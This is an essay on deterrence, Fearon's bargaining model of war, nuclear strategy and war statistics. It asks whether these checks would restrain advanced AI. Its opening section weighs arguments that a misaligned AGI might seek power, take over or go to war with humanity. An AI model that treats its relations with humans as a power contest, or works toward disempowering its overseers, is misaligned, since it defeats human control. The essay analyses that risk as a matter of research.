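# Deterrence, law and the state's monopoly on violence: how they restrain human conflict, and whether they would restrain advanced AI

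## The argument from human peace, and the bargaining model of war

Most conflicts between human groups end without a war, and no war has yet ended humanity. People usually credit three checks for this. Deterrence prevents an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. A state with a monopoly on violence, meaning that it successfully claims to be the only legitimate user of force in its territory, can punish people who attack one another. Courts, arbitration and treaties let the parties to a dispute settle it by rule or by a third party's decision.

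People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether these checks would also restrain powerful AI systems. The hopeful answer rests on an argument from human peace:

1. Human groups have long had opposed goals, and since 1945 some of them have had weapons able to kill on a vast scale.
2. Humanity survived because certain checks made all-out conflict a losing choice.
3. Those checks rest on incentives and do not need shared values.
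4. The same incentives would bind advanced AI.

If all four premises hold, opposed goals between humans and AI need not end in human extinction.

"Advanced AI" here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans at most tasks and can pursue long plans by itself. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers or users do not want. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) that an AI can be misaligned without being conscious, evil or hostile to humans. It only has to act in ways that tend to bring about something people did not want.

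A version of the argument appears in a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The comment responds to the claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to seize power, since power helps with almost everything. The commenter replies that this claim "proves too much", because large countries have great power and goals of their own and yet do not try to take over the world. This overstates how peaceful large countries are, since some have tried to conquer a continent, but the argument only needs such attempts to have stopped short of destroying everyone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, another post on the forum, draws on game theory and evolutionary biology to argue that a misaligned AGI would more probably cooperate with humans or keep out of their way than eradicate them. The economist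 Robin Hanson has made a related case for relying on law over shared values.

The argument's conclusion is about extinction, which is narrower than war or catastrophe. War is large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of a goal. A catastrophe is harm on a vast scale, such as the death of a large part of humanity, that leaves survivors who could rebuild. Extinction is the death of every human being. The checks on human conflict failed to prevent the two world wars, which were catastrophes, but humanity survived. The argument could therefore be sound and still offer little reassurance about catastrophe.

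A war between humans and AI also differs from past wars between human groups because the losing side could be all of humanity, with no other people left. Humans could also survive but have no power over their future, an outcome that expert surveys tend to group with extinction. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated a chance of about 19% that humans lose control of advanced AI and go extinct or suffer something comparably bad. That figure doesn't show how much of the risk is extinction.

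### Fearon's bargaining model

The second and third premises need an account of why armed parties who want incompatible things would choose peace. The standard one comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. Fearon therefore asks why rational leaders ever fight.

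Fearon's model has two sides, A and B, who dispute a stake of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. Fearon subtracts a cost of war from each side's expected winnings. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the stake, which makes the sums easier. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B.

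*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the model to AI using a war that each side is equally likely to win and that destroys 20% of the resources. Each side has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80%, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the resources to each. Both sides therefore prefer a peaceful split to fighting if it gives each of them more than 40%, as splits of 50–50 and 41–59 do. A side that gets exactly 40% is indifferent between the split and war. The bargaining range, the set of peaceful splits that both sides prefer to fighting, thus lies between 40% and 60% for A.

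The two war values always add up to 1 − *d*, so the range is exactly as wide as the share that war destroys. This connects the model to deterrence, because the more destructive a war would be, the more settlements both sides prefer to fighting. If a war between equals would destroy 90% of the stake, it is worth 5% to each side, and both would prefer almost any division. The division need not be fair, since a side that values war at 5% will accept a settlement that leaves it little more than that. Unequal strength can also make the terms lopsided. If A would win nine times in ten and war still destroys a fifth, the range is still 20 percentage points wide, but it now runs from 72% to 92% for A.

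A range of acceptable deals exists even though every gain for A is a loss for B, and the sides don't have to like each other or agree about anything. This supports the third premise, but it rests on several assumptions. Fearon supposes that both sides know there is some true probability of victory, that neither likes all-or-nothing gambles, and that the stake can be divided in any proportion. War must also be a losing choice for whoever decides on it. Fearon treats each side as a single rational actor, which leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the spoils of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he says plainly that such cases matter in practice.

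Fearon also argues that anarchy, the absence of any authority above the parties that can enforce agreements, explains a war only when someone can show how it prevented the parties from reaching a better deal. Scholars of international relations often blame war on anarchy because it leaves nothing to stop a state from attacking. But in the model, attacking is costly and a better deal is available, so a state needs some further reason to attack.

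### Why bargaining still fails

Fearon gives three possible reasons: private information that the sides have an incentive to misrepresent, commitment problems, and indivisible stakes.

Each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each can get better terms by bluffing or by hiding what it knows. Suppose both sides in the example believe they have a 70% chance of winning. With a fifth of the stake lost to fighting, each values war at 56% of the stake, and no split can give both that much. At that level of loss, no split can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances of victory add up to more than 125%.

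Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew how weak the Russian position in Northeast Asia was, but it had no good way to share this knowledge with Russia. The Russians would not have believed a boast about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the war plan would have helped them defeat it.

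How much a mediator could do depends on what the two sides don't know about each other. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal literature, considers a case in which neither side gains by striking first. If each side is unsure only how much the other minds fighting, a mediator can propose dividing what is in dispute in proportion to military strength, and both will accept. If each is unsure how strong the other is, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side must get a larger share to stay peaceful, and a weak side will claim to be strong unless the claim carries some risk of war.

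There are reasons to doubt that secrets explain most wars. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders in a crisis should lower their estimate of their chances of winning when a rival stands firm, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. Powell adds that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, continuing long after the fighters had learned each other's strength. Britain's path to war in 1939 also fits this explanation poorly, because the British government made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and fought once it had become fairly sure.

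Some disputes are over things that can't be divided. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and if war does little enough damage, each claimant may prefer a fight to giving way. Fearon thought this rarely decisive, since states can add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that war over an indivisible prize is itself a lottery, and a destructive one, so both sides would do better with a peaceful lottery at the same odds. Similarly, two firms in a contract dispute do better with arbitration than with a lawsuit when their chances are about the same in either. But the loser of the draw can still go to war, so Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Baliga and Sjöström accept the point about the loser but note that pride or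 ideology can also keep the sides from agreeing to a coin toss at all.

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. The prospect of future dealings does not help, because whoever is betrayed first will be dead and unable to retaliate.

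States face a similar problem when the side that strikes first gains a large advantage. In the example of the 20% war, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. Each side would then need at least 56% of the stake to prefer peace to attacking first, and those shares add up to more than the whole. No division can satisfy both sides once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds 62.5%. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make other bargaining problems harder to resolve peacefully.

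A concession can lead to further demands. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king whose payments to Danish invaders led them to return and demand more. The two sides can sometimes escape the trap through a series of small deals, which may be better than war if power grows smoothly with wealth and the stronger side can keep short-term promises.

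### A power shift, worked through

The most studied commitment problem is the power shift, a change in relative strength that lets one side demand better terms later. The following example uses figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

A and B are evenly matched today. War would destroy 20% of all resources, present and future, and the winner would keep the rest for good. War today is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all resources to B. But B knows that A will soon be able to win with probability 90%. From then on, war will be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the remaining present and future resources to A, so A will accept no less than that share, and B can get at most 28%.

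Now let today's resources make up 10% of the total. The most generous thing that A can do is to hand over all of them. B's best peaceful outcome is then 10 + 0.9 × 28 = 35.2%. That is less than 40%, so B attacks now. The result changes with the share of the total that is on the table today:

| Today's share of all resources | B's best peaceful outcome | B's value for war today | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
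| 5% | 31.6% | 40% | Attacks |
| 10% | 35.2% | 40% | Attacks |
| 16.7% | 40.0% | 40% | Indifferent |
| 30% | 49.6% | 40% | Accepts a deal |

Both sides lose by the attack. A would promise B 45% of everything forever, because it would keep 55%, well above the 40% it can expect from a war. But once A is stronger it can demand 72% and get it, so B can't rely on the promise. The attack happens even though neither side has misjudged the other or hidden anything. B has reason to attack even if it doesn't expect A to invade later, because, in Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown.

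Powell gives the general condition. Let A's chance of victory rise by Δ, and let the future matter so much that today's resources hardly count. B compares (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), its value for war now, with 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), the most that A will leave it later. War now is better for B whenever

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is B's loss from the shift, and the right side is what fighting destroys. In the illustration, B loses 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the shift, and the war destroys 0.20. If A's chance of victory had risen to less than 75%, B would have kept the peace even if it had been offered nothing today.

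Destructive weapons weaken this motive. If the war in the illustration destroyed 25% of everything instead of 20%, B could expect 37.5% from fighting and 39.25% from peace, so it would not attack. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, Powell's condition cannot hold if fighting destroys half the stake or more. This would be reassuring about preventive war between nuclear powers, but it assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. If the rising side will soon be able to win with certainty and little destruction, it can later demand almost everything, and even a very destructive war may look better to B now.

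The historian A.J.P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon makes a more cautious claim about the role of shifting power in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military strength, and a Russian promise to show restraint in the Balkans would have been so hard to enforce that no one proposed it. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. On Fearon's reading, the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but was not the only cause. He also says that a rising state can give up some of the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals make matching gains in territory.

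The bargaining model does not predict which disputes will end in war. Anarchy and secrecy are always present in international politics, as Fearon concedes, yet most of the time there is peace. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, a long period without a great war is weaker evidence for the second premise than it looks, because some such periods would occur by luck.

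### Three games

Writers on conflict often replace the bargaining model with a simpler game in which each of two players chooses between restraint and attack.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. Both therefore attack, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

In a stag hunt, each player likes mutual restraint best but would rather attack than be caught unprepared. The game has two stable outcomes, peace and war, and which one results depends on what each player expects the other to do.

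In the game of chicken, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. A player can win by making itself unable to back down, but if both do this, they collide.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that casts AI safety risks as games, treats races for AI capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. The minister's worst outcome is to honour the limits while the rival secretly builds drone swarms.

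The choice of game matters because the remedies differ. Reassurance cannot end a prisoner's dilemma, since each player would attack even a rival it trusted completely. Someone has to change the payoffs, as the sheriff would for the gunslingers. In a stag hunt reassurance may be enough, and Fearon thinks that two states could easily talk their way to the better outcome. Baliga and Sjöström are less sure. If each side suspects that the other might be one of the few who attack regardless, the most nervous will strike first to be safe, the slightly less nervous will strike for fear of them, and the fear can spread until everyone attacks. They think Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, had this in mind when he described life without a state. An example of chicken comes from the 1750s, when Britain and France both sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio valley to stake a claim.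 Local commanders clashed, and the two governments ended up in a war that neither had wanted.

Researchers disagree about which game describes the relationship between humans and AGI. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes it as a stag hunt with two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one violent, although for some payoffs only the violent one is stable.

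## How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence changes the payoffs in games like these so that attacking looks like a losing choice. The best-known example is the threat to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Americans developed much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, while trying to work out whether that threat would deter the Soviet Union.

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes deterrence from what he calls compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A deterrent threat aims to keep an adversary from starting something, while a compellent threat aims to make it do something, such as withdraw. A driver who stops his car across a road deters others from passing, because they would have to choose to crash into him. Forcing him to move is harder, because another driver must approach so fast that only the stopped driver can prevent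 the crash. Compellence also needs a deadline and a clear demand, since an order to go back, unlike an order to stop, leaves open how far. In June 1945 President Truman compelled French troops to leave Italy's Aosta Valley by announcing that the French army would receive no more American supplies until they did.

Deterrence works before an attack, by influencing what the attacker expects, whereas defence limits the damage if an attack comes. A secret bomb shelter can protect people, but it can't deter an attacker who doesn't know it exists. A missile that can only destroy the enemy's cities may deter an attack, but it will save nobody if the attack comes. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Glenn Snyder tried to combine the two in one theory so that governments could weigh one against the other.

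Deterrence also differs from a balance of power, in which no state or alliance is strong enough to dominate the rest. A weaker state can deter a stronger one if it can do enough harm. When the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Western governments stayed out. In Schelling's view, the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. He does not think Western governments saw the Soviet Union as the stronger side or expected it to suffer less than they would in a war.

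A state can deter by punishment, threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, or by denial, making the attack likely to fail. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, relied on punishment in 1954, when he set out a policy of "massive retaliation". By 1957 he hoped that the countries around the Soviet Union and China would soon be able to hold off a full-scale conventional attack. An aggressor would then have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war itself. But no state has found a way to protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis concludes that such an attack is senseless because of the destruction the attacker would suffer in return.

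### The basic condition

Let *G* be what an attacker expects to gain, *q* the probability that it will suffer retaliation, and *L* the loss that retaliation would cause. The threat deters the attack when

*G* < *q* × *L*.

Suppose a state values a disputed province at 10, on some scale, and the loss from nuclear retaliation at 1,000. Any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to deter it. If the province were worth 100, the chance would have to be above 10%. If the state could also shelter its people well enough to cut the loss to 200, the chance would have to be above 50%. When the threatened loss is very large, a threat can therefore work even if the other side thinks it is probably a bluff.

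Denial reduces the left side of the condition. If it halves the attack's chance of taking the province, *G* falls by half, and so does the chance of retaliation needed to deter the attack.

All three quantities are the attacker's estimates. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) complained that Western commentators took comfort from the uncertainty of nuclear war without asking who was uncertain. Americans might not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how accurate they were, but American uncertainty would not deter the Soviet leaders.

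The condition also assumes that a state that holds back will be safe. Let *r* be the probability that it will suffer the same loss even if it does not attack. What matters then is the difference that attacking makes, and the threat deters only when

*G* < (*q* − *r*) × *L*.

If a state expects that attacking would bring a 90% chance of retaliation and that retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000, the threat outweighs any gain below 900, provided the state would be safe if it held back. If it sees a 50% chance of suffering the same loss even if it holds back, the threat outweighs only gains below 400. If it sees a 90% chance, the threat has no effect. Schelling makes the same point with the threat "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if the other person believes that stopping will save him.

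Leaders may think holding back is more dangerous than attacking, and fear of being attacked is only one possible reason. Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence "is a matter of comparative risks." He imagined Soviet leaders facing a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt spreading from their satellite states into Russia. A surprise attack might then seem to them the smaller risk.

### Why a vulnerable arsenal invites attack

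A state deters nuclear attack with a second-strike capability, meaning forces that survive a surprise attack and can still inflict unacceptable damage. In the 1950s many people assumed that two states with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even if the Americans kept them at ten separate places in very strong shelters, he estimated that each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack on it.

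To see how much survival matters, suppose a state has 400 warheads and half of those that survive a first strike get through the enemy's defences.

| Share of the 400 that a first strike destroys | Warheads that survive | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 |
| 95% | 20 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 2 |
| 99.5% | 2 | 1 |

If an attacker destroys 99.5% of the arsenal instead of 95%, its performance improves by less than five percentage points, but the retaliation shrinks by nine-tenths. Doubling the arsenal from 400 warheads to 800 would help little, because only two would land after a strike that destroyed 99.5% of them. If 20 of the original 400 were hidden where the enemy could not find them, ten would reach their targets even if the other 380 were lost.

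The attacker also has to consider that its strike could go badly. If it will probably destroy 99.5% of the warheads but has a one-in-ten chance of destroying only 80%, about five will reach it on average, and forty if the strike goes badly.

How many warheads are enough to deter an attacker depends on how much damage it would accept. Ten thermonuclear warheads on large cities could kill millions of people, and it is hard to think of a territorial gain worth that. Wohlstetter was less confident that ten would be enough. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and he thought that fairly modest civil defence could keep the damage from ten bombs within limits a government might tolerate. He estimated that killing half the people in a city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton weapons if they had no shelters, about 60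 if they had strong blast shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if their shelters were deep in rock.

Wohlstetter lists six requirements for a retaliatory force, of which surviving the first strike is only one. The force must also operate safely and affordably for years of peace, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters. Because the chances multiply, a weapon with an 80% chance of meeting each of the five wartime requirements has only about a one-in-three chance of meeting them all. Missile submarines were good at surviving, but it was hard to get orders to them, and their small missiles could carry few decoys to confuse the enemy's defences. A state could not easily protect its bombers by spreading them over more bases, because a missile that cost $16 million could destroy a squadron that cost half a billion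 dollars over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour.

Vulnerable arsenals are dangerous even between two states that want nothing from each other. Suppose that suffering a first strike would do either side 100 units of damage, but that a side which struck first would destroy most of the other's weapons and suffer only 20. A leader who puts the chance of an enemy attack above 20% then does better by attacking first. The enemy's leader can make the same calculation, which gives each of them more reason to expect an attack. Schelling calls this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Such an attack is pre-emptive, whereas the preventive wars of the bargaining model come from fear of a slower decline in power.

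If both arsenals can survive an attack, striking first might reduce the loss only from 100 to 95. Waiting is then better unless an enemy attack is almost certain. A leader who gets a warning of incoming missiles also has time to check whether it is true. If the missiles are vulnerable, there may not be enough time, and Baliga and Sjöström note that a faulty warning system could then start a war by itself.

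### Would anyone retaliate?

Once deterrence has failed, retaliation would kill millions more people and might provoke another attack, without reviving anyone already killed. A leader who thought only about consequences might therefore hold back, and an attacker who expected this would have little to fear. The problem is worse when a state threatens to retaliate for attacks on its allies. Schelling observes that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France.

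One remedy is to make holding back very difficult. The United States kept about 7,000 soldiers in West Berlin, far too few to stop the Soviet army. Schelling asks what they could do and answers, "Bluntly, they can die." An American president could hardly have stayed out of the war after their deaths. Soviet troops never crossed into West Berlin. But the Western powers had made no such commitment to the city as a whole, and when East Germany put up the Berlin Wall in 1961, they did not use force against it.

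A state can also threaten to begin something that it may not be able to stop. Schelling calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance". In the earlier example, where the province is worth 10 and nuclear war means a loss of 1,000, a border clash with a 2% chance of growing into nuclear war is enough to deter. The defender only has to be willing to run that 2% risk, not to destroy itself for the province. However, both sides run the risk, and it adds up over repeated crises. If each crisis carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, a war would become more likely than not by the thirty-fifth.

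Governments have also tried to take the decision away from people who might lose their nerve. A 1949 Norwegian directive required officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without government orders, and to treat any order to stop as false. French commentators proposed a law that would put their country's nuclear force beyond civilian control. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." A mistake can trigger an automatic response as readily as an attack can. Schelling accepts that such arrangements can make a threat more credible, but warns that they can be quite dangerous.

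Reputation gives a state another reason to carry out its threats. Schelling thought that the United States had to defend many distant places mainly because, if it gave way in one, the Soviet leaders would not believe its threats about the others. He gives the example of Rome, which failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal. When the Romans then sought an alliance with the Volciani, another Spanish people, the Volciani told them to look for allies where nobody had heard of Saguntum. Reputation is a good reason to fight over a small place when many more disputes lie ahead, but a poor reason to retaliate after an all-out nuclear attack, when a state may have few future disputes left.

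None of these devices fully explains why a ruined country would retaliate, but even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack because the loss would be so large. An attacker would have to be almost sure that no angry leader, surviving commander or standing order would launch the remaining weapons. Schelling argues that a responsible government finds it hard to look irrational when that would be useful, but equally hard to guarantee that it will always act with moderation.

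A threat can also fail because the other side does not notice or believe it. In 1950 China tried to warn the United States that it would fight to keep American forces from occupying all of North Korea. The Americans either missed the warning or did not believe it, and advanced towards the Chinese border in a way that left them badly exposed when the Chinese attacked.

### The security dilemma

Measures that make one state safer often make others less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Jervis contrasts this with safety at home, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Before the First World War, Britain thought it needed a large navy to protect its shipping and its coast. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that this put Germany in no danger, because no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis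 thinks Grey was only partly right, since the British navy could still seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Even a state that wants only to keep what it has must then arm and act like an aggressor. In the nuclear age, this would mean that both sides relied on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other's vulnerable weapons. Jervis thinks the 1950s came close to this, and would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood their position, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

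Arsenals that can survive a first strike ease the dilemma. Missiles on submarines can destroy cities in retaliation, but they are of little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines. Each side can therefore build as many as it likes without threatening the other's ability to strike back. Jervis estimates that deterring a direct attack costs the United States less than 1% of its national income.

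Defences that look harmless can also undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country with a working missile shield or network of city shelters could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis says this was one reason for the agreements that limited missile defences. He admits his argument depends on what leaders believe. If they think more warheads win disputes, they may keep building them even when their submarines are safe.

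### Limited wars between nuclear powers

Survivable arsenals may make smaller wars more likely. If each side is confident that the other will not start a nuclear war, it may feel free to fight below that level. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Jervis gives part of the reason when he says that a state can credibly threaten to destroy cities only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies, because the consequences would be too severe to accept for anything less.

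A rival can also advance in steps that are each too small to fight over. Schelling compares these "salami tactics" to a child who has been told not to go in the water. He dips his feet in from the bank, then stands up, then wades a little, and is soon swimming out of sight.

The paradox is in tension with the threat that leaves something to chance. If a small clash might turn into a nuclear war, the fear of nuclear war will discourage small clashes too. The less likely escalation seems to both sides, the less their nuclear weapons protect them from limited attacks.

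India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought until July 1999 to drive them out, and hundreds of soldiers died, but the Indian government forbade its aircraft to cross the line. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in the part of Kashmir that India controls. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. In May, the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. This time, Indian missiles struck air bases deep inside Pakistan.

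Both episodes fit the paradox, since two nuclear powers fought and kept the fighting limited. They don't show that nuclear weapons caused the fighting, because India and Pakistan had fought three wars before either tested a nuclear device. Pakistan may have attacked at Kargil because it expected its nuclear weapons to limit India's response, and those weapons may be why India stayed on its side of the line. Nuclear deterrence did not prevent war between them, although it may have kept the wars small.

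### Attackers that threats do not reach

If nobody can tell who launched an attack, the threat of retaliation loses most of its deterrent effect. A state might smuggle a bomb into a harbour and deny everything. If the victim were certain to retaliate against an attacker it had identified, but had only a one-in-five chance of identifying the attacker, *q* would fall to 20%. The victim might also strike the wrong state. States that expect to be blamed for others' attacks have less to gain from restraint, so mistaken retaliation raises *r* as well as lowering *q*.

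Threats also do little against an attacker with nothing to lose. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a maker of explosives keeps his hand on a detonator in his pocket. The London police leave him alone because they fear death, but threatening to kill him would be useless. A group with no territory, or a ruler who expects to die whatever he does, may be in a similar position. The ancient Chinese military writer Sun Tzu advised leaving a surrounded army a way out, which gives it something to lose by fighting on.

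A secret doomsday machine would fail for a different reason. Suppose a state secretly builds a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the state. Retaliation is certain, but attackers believe its probability is zero, so the machine deters no one and an attack kills everyone. Schelling says that a state that irrevocably commits to terrible retaliation must be sure the other side understands what will trigger the retaliation and can control its own actions. Even a publicly known machine would not protect the world from accidents.

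Denial avoids some of these difficulties, because a strong defence can make an attack fail whoever launches it and however little the attacker has to lose. Deterrence by punishment needs all of the following conditions:

1. **An identifiable attacker.** The victim must be able to find out who attacked, soon enough and surely enough to act on it.
2. **Something the attacker values, within reach.** Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, says that this requires knowing what an adversary treasures and what scares it.
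3. **Surviving means of retaliation.** These include people with the authority to order it and a way to get the order to the weapons.
4. **A believed threat.** The attacker must know what will bring retaliation and think it likely enough to matter.
5. **An adversary that weighs costs.** It must also control its own forces well enough to hold them back.
6. **Assurance that restraint will be rewarded with safety.** A state that expects to be destroyed anyway has no reason to wait.

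## Whether deterrence has prevented nuclear war, and whether such a war would end humanity

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. According to the second premise of the argument from human peace, deterrence is the reason, and humanity has survived because there has been no nuclear war. But if a nuclear war would have killed hundreds of millions of people and left others alive, deterrence may have prevented a catastrophe without being the reason humans still exist.

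### The case for deterrence

The usual name for the period after 1945 comes from *The Long Peace* (1986), by the historian John Lewis Gaddis. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed ideologies, armies facing each other in Germany, and repeated crises over Berlin and Cuba, but never went to war with each other. Gaddis thought nuclear weapons had made both governments cautious. He also credited other factors, including the concentration of power in two states and the satellites that let each side watch the other.

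The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win with few losses, and that they often misjudge their chances. A leader who faces nuclear weapons can easily see that his cities might be destroyed. In the terms of the bargaining model, both sides may still disagree about who would win, but fighting would be so obviously destructive that the disagreement hardly matters. Waltz concluded that new nuclear states would also become careful, and that a slow spread of the weapons might make war rarer.

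The record since 1949 fits this view. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969, but they have always stopped well short of all-out war. However, much else changed after 1945, which makes it hard to tell how much of this restraint is due to deterrence.

### Other explanations for the peace

John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to prevent another world war, even without nuclear weapons. The victors were broadly content with what they had, and another war like the last one was already a terrible prospect. He compared nuclear war to a fall from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a fall from the fifth. The first is worse to imagine, but people who enjoy life avoid both.

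Nina Tannenwald argues instead in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable. The United States did not use them against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, although neither could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Some non-nuclear states seem to have counted on such restraint, as when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. But the taboo may be weak among the public. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans about a hypothetical war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Almost 60% approved of the strike even when it would kill two million civilians.

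If the taboo is a large part of why there has been no nuclear war, the third premise is also doubtful, because a taboo is a shared value and the checks were supposed to work without shared values.

Trade and norms against seizing territory may have made wars rarer, leaving fewer occasions to use nuclear weapons. Trade alone is a doubtful explanation, because the European powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914. The evidence for the territorial norm is stronger. Mark Zacher found in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that about 80% of territorial wars from 1648 to 1945 ended with land changing hands, against about 30% from 1946 to 2000. Russia has since openly broken this norm by annexing parts of Ukraine.

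### The statistics of war

Some researchers doubt that the long peace needs explaining. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries and that the long peace is part of the decline. He measured deaths in war as a share of the people alive at the time. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, objected that this makes old wars look larger. They collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years and found that those with at least five million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random, a gap of at least 60 years should occur about half the time. When they scaled every war up to today's population, as Pinker does, the average gap fell to 35 years and the chance of a gap that long fell to about 18%. They conclude that the data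 do not establish whether there has been a change.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, examined only wars between states. The 95 wars in his data, from 1823 to 2003, range from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. The death tolls of the larger wars follow a power law. Once a war passes about 7,000 deaths, it has roughly a 30% chance of growing tenfold, however large it already is. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and long quiet periods can occur by chance.

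Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) defines a "large" war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, an average of one every 12.8 years. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, about 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another century to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

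He tested for such a stretch anywhere in 181 years. Someone who expected a change in the 1940s for other reasons, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, can test that stretch alone. If large wars had kept starting at the earlier rate, about ten would have begun in those 64 years, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 6% of the time. This hints at a real change, but the earlier rate includes the unusually violent years from 1914 to 1939.

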